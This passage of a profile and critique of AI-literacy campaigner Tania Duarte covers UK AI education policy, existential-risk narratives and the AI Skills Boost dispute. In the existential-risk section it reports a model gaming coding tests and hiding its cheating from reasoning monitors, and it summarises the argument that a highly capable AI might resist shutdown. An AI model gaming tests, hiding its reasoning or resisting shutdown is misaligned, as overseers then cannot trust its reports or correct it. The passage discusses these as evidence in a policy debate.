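Women in AI Ethics named her one of its 100 Brilliant Women in 2021, and Computer Weekly listed her among its rising stars in 2024.

### The case for public education

Duarte set out her position most fully in an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty. She wrote it with Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, founder of the consultancy Kairoi.

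They begin by pointing out that although Collins Dictionary made "AI" its word of the year for 2023, few people had learned much about the technology. People who lack facts fall back on stories they already share, especially science fiction. Those stories affect which policies people want, and anyone with enough money and skill can use the stories to push an agenda.

Technology companies have both, and they also supply many of the courses. The AI Council, which advised the government, had recommended measures for public AI literacy, but the National AI Strategy included none of them. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia think that people who rely on company courses instead will get a flattering picture of AI, and that the courses turn learners into customers. They conclude that the UK government should develop a national literacy strategy with civil society, and that companies could take part but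 should not dictate it.

The argument is weakest in its last step, from literacy to power. Their evidence is a media literacy programme that made adolescents more inclined to take part in civic life. They "might suppose" that AI literacy would have a similar effect, but a few lines later they write that "the benefits are proven".

They also mention the government's decision to abandon an algorithm for A-level grades during the pandemic. But by their own account there had been no national AI literacy programme, so the students who objected did so without one. Those students could see their grades, while the women in Duarte's 2020 example, who are never shown an advert for a well-paid job, see nothing they could object to. Education would probably make more difference for these women.

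### Is existential risk a marketing story?

In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, asked people to choose the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. The most common choice, at 45%, was that AI would take people's jobs. Loss of human creativity and problem-solving came next at 35%, and 34% chose "humans will lose control of AI".

Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia make the fair criticism that nobody could choose environmental damage because it was not on the list. They link the popular answers to misleading stories about AI, including the "existential risk" narrative, in which AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take power from it. They call that narrative's prominence a symptom of "widespread marketing and lobbying efforts".

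The survey can't support that, because its percentages don't show where people got their fears, and losing control can mean much less than extinction. Someone worried about a benefits office that can't overrule its own software might well have picked the same answer. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also blame science fiction and don't try to separate its influence from that of lobbying.

The idea certainly attracts funding. OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on the safety of "superhuman AI systems", and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). A company that warns of superhuman AI is also advertising how powerful its products may become. Company leaders still speak this way. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief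 executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Dignum criticised the statement in *Thinking in Public*. She thinks the real danger is companies having control without accountability, which is close to Duarte's view.

But the worry predates the products. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that people might be unable to control a superintelligent system at all. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group that shares this worry, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so it seems unlikely that the campaign was lobbying for the industry.

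Researchers who hold the concern argue that an AI system much more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, might resist being switched off. People might get no second chance to correct the mistake, so they would need to solve the problem before building such a system. This argument could be wrong at several points, such as whether these systems will have conflicting goals, but we can't work out which from its funders' motives.

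In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), one researcher gave almost the reverse of Duarte's history. The researcher had known the arguments about extinction risk before 2012 and assumed that colleagues had good reasons to dismiss them. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical, because earlier waves of hype had come to nothing and embarrassment about them kept researchers quiet about the risk.

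Events since then have made loss of control less hypothetical. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model it was training, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, had exploited loopholes in coding tasks, for example by getting tests to pass without solving the problem. When OpenAI penalised signs of cheating in the written reasoning, most of the cheating continued but was no longer visible there. This is far from human extinction, but it is a failure of control in a real system. The 34% who chose loss of control in 2023 seem less misled by a story than they did then.

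Duarte has not addressed this evidence in her main articles since. The two she co-signed in February 2026 are about training, democracy and dependence on American companies, and neither mentions extinction or loss of control. In 2020 she joked to We Get Real AF that Alexa gave her a recipe when she asked for a song, so the machines were "not taking over anytime soon". That was a reasonable joke about a 2020 smart speaker, but it doesn't show what she thinks of today's models.

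*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate into people who fear catastrophe, "accelerationists" who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars concerned with present harm and inequality. Duarte belongs with the critical scholars. She has more in common with some of those who fear catastrophe than her article suggests, because anyone who asks companies to pause AI development must believe, as she does, that companies can pause it.

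### From AI's benefits to refusing it

Duarte was much friendlier to the industry in the 2020 interview than in her recent work. She said that AI could bring "a lot of transformational and positive change", and that it was "very easy to blame big tech for everything". She also said that some of the people most involved in technology wanted clearer rules because they knew how much power they had.

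By February 2026, Duarte and four others had signed *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), which accuses the UK government of "years of cronyism with US Big Tech companies". The first author is Elinor Carmi, a lecturer in data politics, so the phrase may not be Duarte's.

In 2024 Duarte was first author of an editorial on the ethics of AI hype, meaning exaggerated or misleading claims about what AI can or will do. It appeared in *AI and Ethics*, whose board she sits on, and accompanied a collection of research articles that she and colleagues from We and AI edited. The contributors examined how terminology, framing and images lead people to misjudge AI, and how those misjudgements affect policy and business. The collection extended the case against robot pictures to language. In 2025 she also ran a workshop at FAccT, an academic conference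 on fairness in computing.

We and AI then turned to one kind of hype, the narrative of inevitability, which presents AI's spread as something people cannot refuse or redirect. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, published in October 2025, groups efforts to defy this narrative under the four verbs in its title. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits the scheme to "Tania Duarte and colleagues", and Kherroubi Garcia is also an author, so it is fair to call it partly Duarte's work.

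Besides refusal, the scheme includes reclaiming and reimagining, which can mean building AI on different terms, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media did when it made a speech recognition tool with its community's consent. The argument is stronger for particular uses of AI, which a school or an employer can turn down, than for AI research as a whole, since a school that bans chatbots does nothing to slow the laboratories that make them.

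The AI Resist List, a public database that opened on 20 May 2026, uses the same four categories. It lists people and groups opposing what its makers call the "scale at all costs" approach to AI. In one entry, according to Molnar (2026) in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, residents of Quilicura in Chile spent 12 hours posing as a chatbot and answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. In another, a Japanese union petitioned to make IBM disclose the data its AI used in setting wages, and won agreements in its favour. Because the examples were chosen, they can prove that resistance sometimes works but can't be used to estimate how often, and Molnar doesn't claim they can.

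The journalist Karen Hao led *The AI Resist List*, according to Shaastra, so it should not be credited to Duarte. We and AI was one of three supporting organisations, alongside the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. Two journalists, Wael Qarssifi and Verónica Martínez, did the initial research. Ruth and Meyers (2026), in *Tech Futures*, say they worked on the list as copywriter and project manager, and trace its approach to both We and AI's framework and Hao's account of the AI industry as an empire. *The AI Resist List* compares AI to transport, which includes both bicycles and rockets. Despite its name, it objects to the large generative systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, rather than to all AI.

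Duarte's part in the review of chatbot harms is smaller still. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, lists her last of 16 names, as the contact person, while nearly all the others appear as researchers. It sorts harms reported in news and academic work from 2024 and 2025 into 13 groups, including loss of privacy, emotional manipulation, dangerous advice, dependency and damage to critical thinking. This method can establish that a harm has been reported, but not how many users suffer it or whether chatbots help more people than they hurt.

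They conclude that no single policy, technical or literacy measure aimed at particular harms would be enough. This is awkward for We and AI, because literacy is the remedy it exists to provide.

Duarte's argument has changed since 2020, though some of the change is in emphasis. She was already telling businesses then to ask whether they should build a system at all, but she has since dropped most of the reassurance that came with the question.

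### The fight over AI Skills Boost

The dispute with the government began on 9 June 2025, when the prime minister announced a drive to teach students and workers AI skills. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, drafted an open letter in reply. In *Critical AI literacy for all*, Davies (2025) names Duarte among nine people who improved the draft, and she was one of the letter's 70 signatories.

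They welcomed the government's £187 million for digital skills and AI education but asked it to also fund critical AI literacy for everyone, including parents, older people and marginalised communities. They also requested a meeting. They praised "Living with AI", a Scottish course that We and AI helped to create, as an example of what was possible. It's a sensible example, though some of the people asking for public money already made or ran such courses.

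Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, replied on 28 August. She agreed that getting the UK ready for AI took "more than technical training" and wrote that her department was exploring how to expand independent courses. She added that officials would be in touch to arrange a meeting. *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (Davies, 2025) reproduces her reply.

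The meeting never happened. Duarte and nine co-authors wrote in Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers* that the government had "rescinded" its offer. Davies, one of the ten, gives a milder account in *Digital Skills*. He says that ministers changed jobs and the campaigners followed up, but nobody arranged anything, which sounds more like neglect than a decision to withdraw.

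On 28 January 2026 the government expanded the programme, now called AI Skills Boost, and raised its target to 10 million workers by 2030. Adults can take free online courses, some shorter than 20 minutes, and earn a digital badge. The courses teach tasks such as drafting text and doing administrative work, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all*.

In Computer Weekly, Duarte and her co-authors criticised the quality of the courses on the website. Skills England, a public body, had checked only 14 of the 595 listed courses against its standard. Other courses were out of date, no longer existed or misrepresented British copyright and patent law, and 60% charged a fee. Their larger objection was that all 14 approved courses came from big American organisations, which used them to promote their own products, so people would learn to use those products without learning to ask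 whether they should.

The complaints about quality are easy to check and describe faults that are hard to excuse, but some of the other figures need more care. The Computer Weekly article, signed by ten people, states that the website cost £4.1 million. Carmi and colleagues, all five of whom also signed that article, write that the website "may have" cost this much and that nobody has published the exact amount. The two articles also use the figure of 84% differently. One gives it as the share of the public who feel excluded from decisions about AI, and the other as the share who fear that the government will put its partnerships with technology companies before the public interest. Carmi and colleagues attribute their version to an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, so theirs is safer to quote.

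There is a good case for teaching practical skills first. The government reported that only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work, and the Federation of Small Businesses said that 46% of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use it well. Someone whose employer introduces AI next month needs to know how to work with it, whatever they think of the company that made it. Smith (2026), who chairs Skills England, argues in *AI Skills Boost* that a shortage of these skills is holding back the economy. People can also discover a chatbot's mistakes quickly by using it.

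The economic estimates are less convincing than the everyday case. Smith writes that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, a figure that Duarte and her co-authors trace to a consultancy's report on Google's technologies. The government's announcement mentions up to £140 billion a year, and the CBI, an employers' organisation, cites a government estimate of £47 billion a year. These estimates may measure different things, but none measures what a 20-minute course would contribute.

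Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said at the expansion that "change is inevitable, but the consequences of change are not". The first half of that sentence is the problem for Duarte's side, because it implies that people will use AI and can decide only how to adapt to it. The government appointed a panel with trade union and civil society members to advise on how AI affects employment, but this doesn't give the public a say in whether to adopt AI.

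In February 2026 the campaigners opened a new letter for signatures, hosted by We and AI. Duarte does not insist that critical lessons come before technical training; the description of a workshop she co-hosted at King's College London, London Data Week's *Developing Critical AI Literacies*, calls them necessary "prior to, or alongside" it. A course could easily teach people to draft a letter with a chatbot and then to consider who gets the data. It is harder to agree on who should write that course, since a company has little reason to teach its customers when not to use its product.
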